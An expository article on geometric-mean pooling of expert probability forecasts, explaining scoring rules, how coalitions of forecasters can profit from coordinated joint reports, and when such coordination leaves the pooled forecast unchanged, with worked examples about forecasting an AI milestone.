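# Geometric-mean pooling of expert forecasts and its robustness to coordinated reporting

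## What is geometric-mean pooling, and how are forecasts scored?

Geometric-mean pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, combines several people's probability forecasts of the same event into a single forecast. For each possible outcome, the organiser takes a weighted geometric mean of the experts' reported probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The main alternative is the ordinary average, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes these two as by far the most studied methods. If the organiser pays the experts for accuracy, the choice between the methods depends on more than statistics, because payment affects what experts report, and experts who can talk to one another may respond to it as a group.

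### From a panel to one number

A panel forecast starts with a question that events will eventually settle, such as whether an AI system will pass a named test by a named date. A decision maker can answer some of these questions using statistics from past cases, but when there are too few cases, she has to rely on expert judgement, as Chun and Shachter (2012) point out in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*. She may then hire a panel and pay each member according to the reports and the outcome.

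Experts on AI disagree a great deal. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, an ongoing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked its members whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave 60%. Wladawsky-Berger's summary (2025) puts the top quartile of experts at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30%. Across all the survey's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

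An organiser often publishes the whole spread of forecasts, but a decision usually needs one number. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami, so that she can decide whether to order an evacuation. Three equally trustworthy weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The meteorologist could choose a single figure by intuition, but a fixed formula keeps the organiser's own opinion of the event out of the result. This matters to the decision maker in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012), who thinks it improper to add his own judgement. His opinion of the experts can still enter through the weights, which are non-negative numbers that add up to one and express how far he trusts each expert.

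### Three ways to pool five forecasts

Suppose five experts, each with a weight of one fifth, give probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% that a named AI milestone will be reached by a set date.

The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted, here 20%. Surveys of AI forecasts often publish medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives group medians for the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 3 for the public. Changing an outer report doesn't move the median as long as the report stays on the same side of it, so the median would still be 20% if the expert at 70% went up to 99%.

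The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

(5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 70) / 5 = 29%

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. For example, an organiser who believed that exactly one of the five experts had the right model of AI progress, but had no idea which, should forecast 29%.

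The geometric-mean pool is easiest to compute from odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and their magnitude grows without limit as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

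| Report | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.41 |
| 70% | 2.333 | 0.85 |
| Average of the log odds | 0.296 | −1.22 |

The average of the five log odds is −1.22. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.296, which correspond to a probability of 0.296/1.296, or 22.8%. This is the panel's geometric-mean pool, and it is well below the linear pool and a little above the median.

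Nothing in this calculation looks like a geometric mean of probabilities, so the equivalence needs a proof. Write p₁ to pₙ for the reports and w₁ to wₙ for the weights. Let G be the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes", and H that of the probabilities of "no":

G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

H = (1 − p₁)^w₁ × (1 − p₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ

For the five experts G is 0.195 and H is 0.658. Together they make about 0.85 and not one, so they cannot serve as probabilities for "yes" and "no" as they stand. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, give this as the reason for normalising. Dividing both by their sum gives a pooled probability P = G/(G + H) for "yes" and 1 − P = H/(G + H) for "no". When one then takes the odds, the sum cancels:

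P/(1 − P) = G/H = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^wₙ

The right-hand side is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the pool's log odds are the weighted average of the experts' log odds. For a yes/no question, rescaling the geometric mean of the probabilities, taking the geometric mean of the odds and averaging the log odds therefore all give the same pooled forecast.

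The log-odds description also suggests a reason to pool this way. By Bayes' rule, an expert's log odds after seeing some evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Neyman observes that if the experts started from a common view, the geometric-mean pool is what a hypothetical expert would believe on receiving evidence of average strength. Averaging is right when two experts have read the same report, since they share one piece of evidence, but if they hold independent pieces, the terms should be added, and averaging understates their combined strength. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, Tammet and colleagues get 55% from the linear pool, 57% from the geometric-mean pool and 63% from multiplying the odds, and they derive the conditions under which each rule gives the correct answer. Finding out which conditions real panels meet requires looking at the record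 of past forecasts.

### Small probabilities and the list of outcomes

The pools differ most when somebody reports a very small or very large probability. Suppose the most sceptical of the five experts lowers their forecast from 5% to 0.5%. The median stays at 20% and the linear pool falls from 29% to 28.1%, but the geometric-mean pool falls from 22.8% to 15.6%. The expert's forecast has changed by less than five percentage points, but its log odds have fallen from −2.94 to −5.29, a larger change than going from 40% to 10%.

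In the extreme case, a single report of 0% with positive weight makes the geometric-mean pool 0% whatever the other experts report, unless one of them reports 100%. The formula then gives zero divided by zero. Neyman therefore defines the pool only for reports that give every outcome some probability. An organiser can ensure this by rejecting reports outside a range such as 1% to 99%.

With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling still takes the geometric mean of the forecasts for each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. In an example of Neyman's, one forecaster gives 60% to sun, 36% to cloud and 4% to rain, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric means are 15, 3 and 2, so the pool gives 75% to sun, 15% to cloud and 10% to rain. The linear pool would give 67.5% to sun.

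In this example, if the organiser merges cloud and rain into "no sun" before pooling, the two forecasters give sun 60% and 75%. The geometric-mean pool for sun is then 68% instead of 75%, even though neither forecaster has changed their mind. Pettigrew and Weisberg state the general point that a geometric pool exists only relative to a specified list of outcomes. The linear pool avoids this problem because its figure for sun depends only on what the experts said about sun. The choice of outcomes matters in practice for AI milestones. An organiser who asks "before 2030, or not?" may publish a different probability for "before 2030" from one who offers the same experts a choice of "before 2030", "in the 2030s" and "later".

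### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that sets an expert's reward from the report and the outcome. The obvious formula, which pays the expert the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred, rewards exaggeration, as Neyman shows with a similar case. The panel member who believes the milestone has a 20% chance of being reached expects 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 if he reports that belief, but 0.8 if he claims to be certain that the milestone will not be reached.

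The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. If the milestone is reached, the expert who said 70% receives ln 0.7, or −0.36, and the one who said 5% receives ln 0.05, or −3.00. If the date passes without it, they receive −1.20 and −0.05. The quadratic score, known to many forecasters as the Brier score, is minus the squared distance between the report and a perfect forecast, which puts 100% on what happened. For a yes/no question with a report of x, the score is −2(1 − x)² if the answer is yes and −2x² if it is no. Adding a fixed fee to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the incentives, so negative rewards need not mean that experts pay to take part.

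Here is what the expert who believes 20% can expect from four different reports under each rule:

| Report | Paid the probability itself | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | minus infinity | −0.40 |
| 10% | 0.74 | −0.545 | −0.34 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.68 | −0.500 | −0.32 |
| 30% | 0.62 | −0.526 | −0.34 |

Under both the logarithmic and the quadratic score, experts maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. For the logarithmic score, an expert who believes an event has probability p but reports x has an expected score of p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its derivative with respect to x is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below p, zero when x equals p and negative when x is above p. The expected score is therefore highest when the expert reports p, whatever the value of p.

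A rule with this property is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if reporting the true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The second condition matters because a flat fee is also proper, even though it pays the expert the same amount for any report.

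The two scores penalise mistakes differently. Under the quadratic score, the expert in the table loses 0.02 whether he lowers his report to 10% or raises it to 30%. Under the logarithmic score, he loses 0.044 at 10% but only 0.026 at 30%, and a report of 0% exposes him to an infinite loss. Such severe penalties may be useful to an organiser who needs to tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. They are less suitable in a contract, because no fixed fee can cover an unlimited loss. For that reason, Chun and Shachter consider the logarithmic score less attractive as a means of payment and propose a modified version with a floor.

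All of this applies to an expert who acts alone, wants the highest expected reward and does not care what figure the organiser publishes. A coalition, meaning two or more experts who agree on what to report, may behave differently for either of two reasons. A profit-seeking coalition coordinates only to raise its members' total reward. Chun and Shachter prove that members whose own forecasts differ can do this under both of these scores, whatever the outcome. An agenda-driven coalition coordinates to move the pooled forecast towards a number it prefers, and may accept a lower reward to do so.

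## How can experts earn more by filing the same report?

Experts who disagree can guarantee themselves a higher total reward by all reporting the same forecast, somewhere between their own. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, credit this observation to French, in a 1983 report for the University of Manchester. In their example, three experts put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Each receives one minus the square of the forecast's error, which is the quadratic score on a different scale. If they report honestly, they earn a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all report their average, 60%, they earn 2.52 and 1.92, a gain of 0.14 either way.

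The experts gain because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. On a dry day the expert at 90% loses 0.81, about twice as much as the other two together. Moving him down to 60% reduces his loss by 0.45, while moving the other two up to 60% adds only 0.31 to theirs. Any joint report (the one forecast that every member files) from 54.6% to 63.7% raises the coalition's total whether or not it rains, so the members don't have to file the exact average.

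### Why a strictly proper score invites collusion

In 2011, Chun and Shachter gave the name "arbitrage" to coordinated misreporting that raises a coalition's total reward whatever the outcome. They note that French had suggested arbitrage was possible under concave scores, where the average of several forecasts always earns more than the forecasts earn on average. Chun and Shachter proved that on yes/no questions it is possible under every strictly proper score, concave or not, for every coalition whose members disagree. They assume only that the score varies smoothly with the report.

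A coalition can find the right joint report from the difference between what a forecast earns if the answer is yes and what it earns if the answer is no. Under a strictly proper score, this difference grows continuously as the forecast rises, so some forecast between the members' own has a difference equal to the average of theirs. If they all file that forecast, the coalition's total differs between "yes" and "no" by exactly as much as it did under honest reporting. The switch therefore changes the total by the same amount in both cases.

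This amount is positive because the score is strictly proper, the same property that gives a lone expert a reason to report honestly. An outsider whose own belief equals the joint report would expect that report to earn more than any other, so she would expect the coalition to gain by switching to it. The coalition's total changes by the same amount whether the answer is yes or no, so its actual gain equals the gain she expects and must be positive.

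Under the quadratic score as defined earlier, an expert who forecasts x earns 4x − 2 more if the answer is yes than if it is no. This difference is linear in x, so averaging the differences means averaging the forecasts, and the joint report is the coalition's linear pool. Under the logarithmic score the difference is ln x − ln(1 − x), the log odds, and averaging the log odds makes the joint report the geometric-mean pool.

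For questions with more than two outcomes, Chun and Shachter proved the result for the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores, the three most commonly used. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. It isn't concave, and the plain average can fail under it. Two experts who believe 10% and 40% gain whatever happens if they both report 27.5%, but if they both report the plain average of 25% and the event happens, they do worse than if they had been honest. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, also by Neyman and Roughgarden, extends the result to a wider class of scores with any number of outcomes. An organiser has more options if each expert's reward can also depend on the other experts' reports.

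### The surplus under the logarithmic score

Suppose the organiser pays each member of a coalition a multiple of the logarithmic score. Let a₁, …, aₙ be these multiples and A their sum. Dividing each multiple by A gives weights wᵢ = aᵢ/A that add up to one. If every member receives the plain score, each multiple is one and A is the number of members.

For any outcome, let p₁ to pₙ be the members' honest probabilities and g their weighted geometric mean. Let Z be the sum of g over all possible outcomes. The coalition's geometric-mean pool gives the outcome a probability of g/Z.

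If that outcome occurs, honest members earn in total

a₁ ln p₁ + … + aₙ ln pₙ = A (w₁ ln p₁ + … + wₙ ln pₙ) = A ln g

If they have all filed the pool instead, they earn

A ln(g/Z) = A ln g − A ln Z

Subtracting the honest total leaves the surplus:

surplus = −A ln Z

The calculation depended on the chosen outcome only through g, which has cancelled, so the coalition collects −ln Z per unit of weight whichever outcome occurs.

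This is a gain only if Z is below one. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. So for each outcome

g ≤ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Summing both sides over all the outcomes gives Z on the left. On the right, each member's probabilities sum to one, so the weighted average of those sums is also one. Z is therefore at most one, and it is strictly less than one if any two members give different probabilities to any outcome. Chun and Shachter reach the same conclusion using Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages that includes this inequality as a special case.

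Suppose the sceptic at 5% and the optimist at 70% from the panel of five pool their forecasts with equal weights. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.187 for "yes" and 0.534 for "no". These sum to Z = 0.721, so the joint report is 0.187/0.721, or 25.9%. If AI reaches the milestone, the pair's total score is −3.352 with honest reports and −2.698 with the joint report. If it doesn't, the totals are −1.255 and −0.601. The joint report raises their total by 0.654 in both cases, which is twice −ln 0.721. If the organiser pays $100 per unit of score, she pays the pair an extra $65.

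The extra money comes from rescaling. As a group, honest members earn what they would if each had given 18.7% to "yes" and 53.4% to "no", which leaves 28% of the probability unused. Rescaling makes the two probabilities add up to 100%, which raises both. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happens, so the group earns more whichever outcome that is.

The surplus depends heavily on how far apart the members' beliefs are. Experts at 10% and 20% would gain only 0.02 between them. Chun and Shachter point out that under the quadratic score, a pair at 20% and 80% earns nine times the surplus of a pair at 40% and 60%, because the disagreement is three times as large and the surplus grows with its square. Under the logarithmic score, the ratio is about eleven. The two scores diverge further near the ends of the scale. If the sceptic believed 0.5% instead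 of 5%, the pair's surplus would rise from 0.65 to 1.00 under the logarithmic score, but only from 0.42 to 0.48 under the quadratic. A pair's quadratic surplus cannot exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic surplus grows without limit as one member approaches 0% and the other 100%.

Recruiting more members never lowers the total surplus, but it may add little. If all five experts on the panel joined, they would gain 0.80 in total, or 0.16 each, compared with 0.33 each for the pair. The gain per expert is smaller because the three experts in the middle add less disagreement.

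### The largest gain a coalition can guarantee

The two experts at 5% and 70% would profit from filing any shared forecast between 18.7% and 46.6%, because it would give each outcome a higher probability than the geometric mean of their original probabilities for that outcome. The linear pool, 37.5%, is in this range. Filing it would gain them 1.39 if AI reached the milestone and 0.32 if it did not. Filing 25.9% would gain them 0.65 in either case, so it is the better choice for a coalition that wants the largest guaranteed profit.

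*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* proves that, for the logarithmic score, the geometric-mean pool is the only joint report that maximises the coalition's smallest gain over the possible outcomes. The pool yields the same gain in every outcome, so another report with an equal or larger guaranteed gain would have to score at least as well as the pool in every outcome. That report would therefore give every outcome at least as much probability as the pool does. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the two reports must be identical.

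The surplus formula also rules out doing better by coordinating on different reports. If the members replaced any set of different reports with the geometric-mean pool of those reports, their total would rise in every outcome. The best plan is therefore a common report, and the best common report is the pool of their true beliefs.

A coalition might file a number other than the pool if a member had a strong opinion. Chun and Shachter observe that an intermediary who wanted the highest expected payment, and trusted her own forecast, should file that forecast for every account. She would then be taking a risk on her own judgement, whereas filing the pool requires no judgement about the event.

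### Side payments

The surplus goes to the coalition as a whole and isn't automatically shared among its members. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so each member expects to lose by filing anything other than his own belief. When the sceptic moves from 5% to 25.9%, he gains 1.65 if AI reaches the milestone and loses 0.25 if it doesn't. He thinks the second outcome is far more likely, so he expects to lose 0.15. The optimist, who moves from 70% down to the same report, expects to lose 0.42.

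Each nevertheless expects his partner to gain more than he loses. By the sceptic's belief, the optimist's expected reward rises by 0.81, because the joint report removes much of the optimist's error. By the optimist's belief, the sceptic's expected reward rises by 1.08. They disagree about which of them benefits, but both calculate a total gain of 0.65, so a deal to share it could leave each expecting to earn more.

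Neyman gives a simple formula for one. Each member ends up with what his honest report would have earned, plus an equal share of the surplus. For the pair, the share is 0.33 each:

| Expert and outcome | Honest report | Joint report | Side payment | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, milestone reached | −3.00 | −1.35 | −1.32 | −2.67 |
| 70%, milestone reached | −0.36 | −1.35 | +1.32 | −0.03 |
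| 5%, not reached | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.58 | 0.28 |
| 70%, not reached | −1.20 | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.88 |

The sceptic pays the optimist 1.32 if AI reaches the milestone, and the optimist pays the sceptic 0.58 if it doesn't. Either way, both end up with about 0.33 more than they would have earned by reporting honestly. Since neither's gain depends on the outcome, they can accept the deal without settling their disagreement. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) uses a separate term, expected arbitrage, for the broader case in which members gain only in expectation, according to their own beliefs.

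The side payments amount to a bet on the milestone. Two people who put its probability at 5% and 70% could make such a bet without misreporting, and each would expect to profit, but the bet would only move money between them. The joint report also brings in 0.65 from the organiser.

In practice, the members have to trust each other to make the side payments when the question resolves, which for an AI milestone may be years later. They also have to tell each other what they really believe, and the formula doesn't always reward them for it. If the sceptic, who believes 5%, knows that the optimist believes 70%, he can tell the coalition that he believes 3%. This exaggerates their disagreement and therefore the surplus that the formula divides. His expected final reward, calculated from his true belief, rises from 0.129 to 0.175.

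Chun and Shachter have a more favourable result for the quadratic score. They assume that the coalition files its weighted average, that it divides the surplus in proportion to the members' weights, and that each member expects the average of the others' true forecasts to equal his own. Honesty within the coalition is then an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by misleading the others as long as they are honest. The last assumption suits people who trust the wisdom of crowds and haven't yet heard one another's forecasts, but not a sceptic who has just learned that his partner's forecast is 70%.

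None of these difficulties arises when one owner controls all the accounts, because he keeps the total. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts from its users, files an identical report for everyone, and rewards each user as if it had passed on that user's own forecast. Under the logarithmic score, a portal that files its users' geometric-mean pool pays them A ln g, receives A ln g − A ln Z from the organiser, and keeps the difference. Its operator needn't know anything about the question, and its users may never learn that they belonged to a coalition. Whether the organiser's pooled forecast moves as a result depends on how she pools and weights the reports.

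### A different sense in which members gain

The sceptic and the optimist each gained 0.33 on a yes/no question, which appears to contradict a recent theorem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proves that two members with different beliefs cannot both gain from a geometric-mean pool when there are only two outcomes, although they can when there are three or more.

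The explanation lies in what counts as a gain. Lee and colleagues study neural networks such as language models, and they model a network as a set of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance over the next word, and the network's own distribution is their geometric-mean pool. A subagent's welfare in an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to that outcome. To find out whether a subagent gains from membership, they average its welfare under the pool's probabilities, average it again under the subagent's own probabilities, and subtract:

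gain = Σ P(o) ln p(o) − Σ p(o) ln p(o)

Here P is the pool, p is the subagent's own distribution, and the sums run over all outcomes o. Both sums contain the same ln p(o) because the subagent's "report" never changes. They differ in the probability assigned to each outcome. With payments, the members do change their reports, and the comparison holds for each outcome separately, so there is no need to average under anyone's belief.

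By this measure, the experts at 5% and 70% both lose. The sceptic's log probabilities average −0.20 when weighted by his own belief and −0.82 when weighted by the pool's 25.9%. The optimist's average falls from −0.61 to −0.98.

With only two outcomes, the two members can't both gain. The pool lies between their forecasts, so the lower member sees the probability of "yes" go up, which he welcomes only if his own forecast is above 50%. The higher member sees it go down, which he welcomes only if his forecast is below 50%. Both conditions can't hold, because the higher forecast would then be below the lower one.

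With a third outcome, the members can agree on a favourite while disagreeing about the rest. Suppose one gives 90%, 8% and 2% to three outcomes and the other gives 90%, 2% and 8%. Their pool is 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. It gives the favourite a higher probability than either member did, and each gains about 0.016 by Lee and colleagues' measure. Lee and colleagues also prove that a linear pool can never benefit one member in this sense without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Experts can still profit from a linear pool when an organiser pays them by the logarithmic score, as the pair at 5% and 70% did when they filed theirs and made a guaranteed profit.

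Averaging under the pool's probabilities makes sense for a network that acts by sampling from its pooled distribution, because the pool then determines how often each outcome occurs. A panel's forecast of an AI milestone doesn't control whether the milestone is reached, and the organiser pays according to the outcome that occurs.

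## Does the profitable joint report change the pooled forecast?

A profitable joint report does not have to change the pooled forecast. If the organiser pays by the logarithmic score, pools by the geometric mean, and gives the coalition's members the same relative weights in both, the joint report with the largest guaranteed gain produces the same pooled forecast as honest reports would.

In the panel of five, the sceptic at 5% and the optimist at 70% both report 25.9%, while the other three stay at 10%, 20% and 40%. The pair's honest forecasts have log odds of −2.94 and 0.85, which add up to −2.10. Their joint reports have log odds of −1.05 each, which also add up to −2.10. The pool averages the log odds of all five experts, so the average stays at −1.22 and the geometric-mean pool stays at 22.8%.

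The switch moves the results of the other two methods in opposite directions. The linear pool falls from 29% to 24.4%, because 25.9% is below the pair's average of 37.5%. The median rises from 20% to 25.9%, because the sceptic's report has moved from below the middle report to above it. A pair can control the median especially easily in a panel this small. With two of the other experts at 10% and 40%, any number between those that the pair jointly reports becomes the median, whatever the fifth expert reports.

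### Why the geometric-mean pool stays put

The proof works for any number of outcomes and a coalition of any size. As before, let a₁, …, aₙ be the multiples of the logarithmic score that the organiser pays the members, and A their sum. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the members' weights in the pool, and V their sum, which is below one if there are experts outside the coalition. The assumption is that each member's share of V equals their share of A, so that vᵢ/V = aᵢ/A.

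The joint report gives each outcome a probability of g/Z. As in the surplus formula, g is the geometric mean of the members' honest probabilities for that outcome, weighted by these shares.

To pool the reports, the organiser multiplies the experts' probabilities for the outcome together, each raised to the power of the expert's weight, and rescales at the end. Honest members contribute

p₁^v₁ × … × pₙ^vₙ = g^V

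If they file the joint report instead, they contribute

(g/Z)^v₁ × … × (g/Z)^vₙ = (g/Z)^V = g^V × Z^(−V)

The outsiders contribute the same as before, so the joint report multiplies the product for this outcome by Z^(−V). Since Z is a sum over all outcomes, this factor is the same for each of them, and the final rescaling removes it.

For the pair, Z is 0.721 and V is 0.4, so the factor is 1.14. The panel's geometric mean rises from 0.195 to 0.222 for "yes" and from 0.658 to 0.750 for "no". Their ratio stays the same, so the pooled forecast does too. The surplus also depends only on Z, so the coalition can collect it without changing the pooled forecast.

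If the panel contains several separate coalitions, the argument applies to each in turn. If all five experts join one coalition, they all report 22.8%, and the organiser publishes that figure.

If the organiser adjusts the pooled forecast afterwards, the pair's coordination doesn't affect the result, because she starts from the same number. Coordination can affect the result if she adjusts the reports before pooling them. For example, if she discards the highest and lowest reports as outliers, honest reporting leaves her with 10%, 20% and 40%, which pool to 20.9%. After the pair coordinates, she discards 10% and 40% instead, and the remaining three reports pool to 23.8%.

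### Matching the score to the pool

Chun and Shachter noticed the corresponding fact about the quadratic score. They generally regard cooperation as distorting what the decision maker learns, with one significant exception, which is when she pays by the quadratic score and uses only the weighted average of the forecasts. A coalition then reports its own weighted average, and replacing its members' forecasts with that average doesn't change the average of all the forecasts, again provided that the weights match.

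Neither pool is safe under the other's score. Under the quadratic score, the joint report with the largest guaranteed gain for the sceptic and the optimist is 37.5%:

| Pooled forecast | Honest reports | Both file 25.9% (logarithmic score) | Both file 37.5% (quadratic score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric-mean pool | 22.8% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| Linear pool | 29.0% | 24.4% | 29.0% |
| Median | 20.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% |

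The two safe combinations are instances of a general rule. In 1930 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that four properties single out the means computed by transforming each number, averaging the results and undoing the transformation. One of these properties is that replacing each number in a subset with the subset's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. The geometric-mean pool for a yes/no question is such a mean, with log odds as the transformation. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* extends Kolmogorov's result to weighted forecasts and to more than two outcomes, and connects it to payment. On yes/no questions, every continuous strictly proper score has a matching pool of this type, which is also the joint report with the largest guaranteed gain.

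No score makes the pair's joint report match the panel's honest median, because the report depends only on the pair's beliefs, while the median depends on the middle expert's belief.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore recommend that an organiser who expects collusion and has already settled on a pooling method pay by the matching score, so that colluding experts combine their forecasts as she would have. There may also be independent reasons to pair a score with its matching pool. Neyman considers two weather models that put the chance of an extreme event at 0.1% and 20%. The linear pool is about 10%, roughly half the less informed model's figure, while the geometric-mean pool is 1.6%. A forecaster who needs to distinguish very unlikely events from somewhat unlikely ones has reason to prefer both the logarithmic score and the geometric mean. A consultant looking for close election races doesn't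 care whether a candidate's chance is 0.1% or 1%, and could reasonably choose the quadratic score and the linear pool.

The joint report leaves the pool unchanged only if the scoring rule exactly matches the pooling method. Chun and Shachter's version of the logarithmic score, which limits the expert's possible loss, adds a small constant to each probability before taking logarithms. With a constant of 0.01, the pair's best guaranteed report is 27.0% instead of 25.9%, and the panel's geometric-mean pool rises from 22.8% to 23.2%. An organiser might well accept this error in return for bounded payments.

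### When the pool and the payments use different weights

An organiser often trusts some experts more than others but pays them all on the same terms. Suppose she gives the five experts pool weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, in order from the lowest forecast to the highest. If they all report honestly, the pooled forecast is 30.2%.

If she pays everyone the same multiple of the logarithmic score, the pair still reports 25.9%, because the most profitable joint report depends on the payments and not on her pool weights. The pool falls to 22.8%, the same as if she had trusted all five experts equally, so her judgement about these two has no effect on the result.

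The pair's log odds average −0.10 under the organiser's weights and −1.05 under the payment weights. The pair holds 0.4 of the total weight, so the joint report changes the pool's log odds by 0.4 × (−1.05 + 0.10) = −0.38. This moves the pool towards the member whom the organiser trusts less than her payments imply. The problem depends only on how weight is divided within the coalition, so the organiser could have given the three outsiders any weights without creating it.

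The organiser can restore the protection by paying the optimist three times the sceptic's multiple. The experts' best guaranteed report is then 47.5%, and the pool stays at 30.2%. But Neyman and Roughgarden have in mind an organiser whose opinion of each expert's trustworthiness is private, and paying one expert three times as much as another would reveal it. She must also settle the weights before the experts report. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help, since the coalition doesn't use them.

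A related problem arises if Chun and Shachter's web portal places one large wager for all its users instead of filing a report for each. If the organiser counts the sceptic and the optimist as one account and weights accounts equally, the pair's share of the pool drops from two fifths to one quarter, and the pooled forecast becomes 22.1%. A merged report must have the combined weight of the people it replaces, and Neyman includes this requirement in the axioms for pooling.

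### When the organiser scores one question and pools another

The proof also requires the organiser to score and pool the same list of outcomes. Suppose she asks two experts when AI will reach a milestone and scores them on three ranges: before 2030, in the 2030s, and later. One gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives 10%, 30% and 60%. She wants to publish only the probability of "before 2030", so she pools the two figures for that range as answers to a yes/no question. If both reports are honest, pooling 60% and 10% gives 29.0%.

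The experts maximise their guaranteed gain over the three ranges. The geometric means are 0.245, 0.3 and 0.245, and dividing each by their sum, 0.790, gives a joint report of 31.0%, 38.0% and 31.0%. This report earns them a surplus of 0.47 whichever range turns out to be right. The organiser now receives 31.0% from both experts and publishes 31.0%.

The same mechanism can shift the forecast by much more than two percentage points. For example, two experts might both give 50% to "before 2030", the question the organiser publishes, while one gives the two later ranges 49% and 1% and the other gives them 1% and 49%. An honest pool would give 50% to "before 2030". The experts' geometric means are 0.5, 0.07 and 0.07, so their joint report gives it 78.1%, although neither has an interest in making the milestone look closer. The geometric mean lowers the probabilities of the two later ranges, where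 they disagree, and rescaling then raises the probability of the range where they agree.

The remedy is to pool all three ranges before reading off the one of interest. The organiser would then publish 31.0% in the first example and 78.1% in the second, whether or not the experts coordinated. She may not want to publish 78.1%, since both experts believe 50%. Pooling all three ranges prevents collusion from changing the forecast, but the forecast still depends on how she divides up the outcomes, because she is using the geometric mean.

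### When the coalition chooses another profitable report

So far the coalition has chosen the joint report with the largest guaranteed gain. But the pair can safely file anything from 18.7% to 46.6%, and each joint report produces a different pool:

| Both file | Geometric-mean pool | Gain if milestone reached | Gain if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 20.0% | 0 | 0.84 |
| 25.9% | 22.8% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
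| 37.5% | 26.9% | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| 46.6% | 29.9% | 1.83 | 0 |

The pair can thus move the pooled forecast anywhere between 20.0% and 29.9% and still earn at least as much in total as they would have with honest reports, whichever outcome occurs. Outside that range, they would earn less than with honest reports in one of the two outcomes.

The pair couldn't widen the range by filing two different numbers. If both instead filed the geometric-mean pool of those numbers, together they would earn more in either outcome, and the organiser's pool would be the same.

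A coalition has a wider range of safe joint reports when its members disagree more. If the experts at 10% and 20% had formed the coalition instead, their safe joint reports would run only from 14.1% to 15.1%, and they could put the pool between 22.8% and 23.3%. If all five experts joined, the pool would equal their joint report, which could safely be anywhere from 19.5% to 34.2%. Coalitions have similar freedom under the quadratic score, where the three rain forecasters could put the linear pool anywhere from 54.6% to 63.7%.

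An intermediary who trusts her own forecast would report it instead of 25.9%. If she controls the pair's accounts and believes 40%, the pool rises to 27.7%. She still gains in either outcome, by 1.52 if AI reaches the milestone and by 0.23 if it does not. Her opinion now has two fifths of the weight in the pooled forecast, although the organiser never hired her. The invariance result therefore protects the organiser against a coalition that takes the largest guaranteed gain, but not against every coalition that guarantees itself a profit.

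### What the organiser loses when the number stays the same

Even when the pool doesn't move, the organiser pays the coalition its surplus and loses information that she might have used for other purposes.

The organiser can no longer see how much her experts disagree. With honest reports, the forecasts run from 5% to 70%, and the second lowest and second highest are 10% and 40%. After the pair coordinates, the forecasts run from 10% to 40%, and the second lowest and second highest are 20% and 25.9%. Anyone who judged the uncertainty by the spread of forecasts would think the panel much closer to a consensus than it is. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that an organiser who sees her experts disagree may want to consult more of them. Chun and Shachter add that she may lose the benefit of drawing on different sources of information.

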